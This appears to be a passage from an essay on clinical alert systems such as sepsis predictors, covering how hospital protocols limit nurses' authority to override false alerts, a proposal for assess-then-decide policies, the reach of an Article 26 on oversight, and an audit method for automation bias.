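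Nurses' accounts show how protocols can limit their power to act on their own judgement. Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who doubted the chest sensor, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 about a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can change the white blood cell count much as an infection can. The hospital's protocol required a blood test. She could override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She took the blood, and the patient did not have sepsis. Adam Hart also needed a doctor to change the treatment that a protocol required.

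These are individual accounts. There are probably opposite cases, in which a nurse was sure an alert was wrong and following the protocol saved the patient, but nobody has collected them. Beebe's blood test was also a fairly small intervention, and many hospitals would reasonably accept some unnecessary tests to catch one case of sepsis. The fluids that Hart refused to give carried a much greater risk.

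Employers could therefore require a nurse to assess every patient with an alert within a set time, without requiring a particular treatment. After the visit, the nurse could decline or postpone a risky treatment on her own authority, provided that she records why and a doctor reviews the patient promptly. The employer would still get most of what it wants, because no patient with an alert would be forgotten. This takes more staff time where false alerts are common. The Massachusetts hospitals had 24 false alerts for every true one when researchers counted each prediction. At that rate, an employer would need to reduce the alerts before it could reasonably demand a visit for each.

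Even where Article 26 applies, it would not guarantee that the nurse who has seen the patient can override an alert. An organisation must give authority to the people it assigns to oversight, but it could assign a doctor, who might be on another floor, and give the nurse no authority.

An audit can find out how often staff follow an output they disagree with if it records their opinions separately from their actions. In 9 of the 200 cases, staff first judged correctly but then followed a wrong output. Suppose the auditor asks what each worker believed when she acted, and in 5 of the 9 cases the worker says she thought the system was wrong but had to follow the protocol. More training on automation bias would not have helped in those 5 cases, because the worker lacked permission to act on her own judgement.
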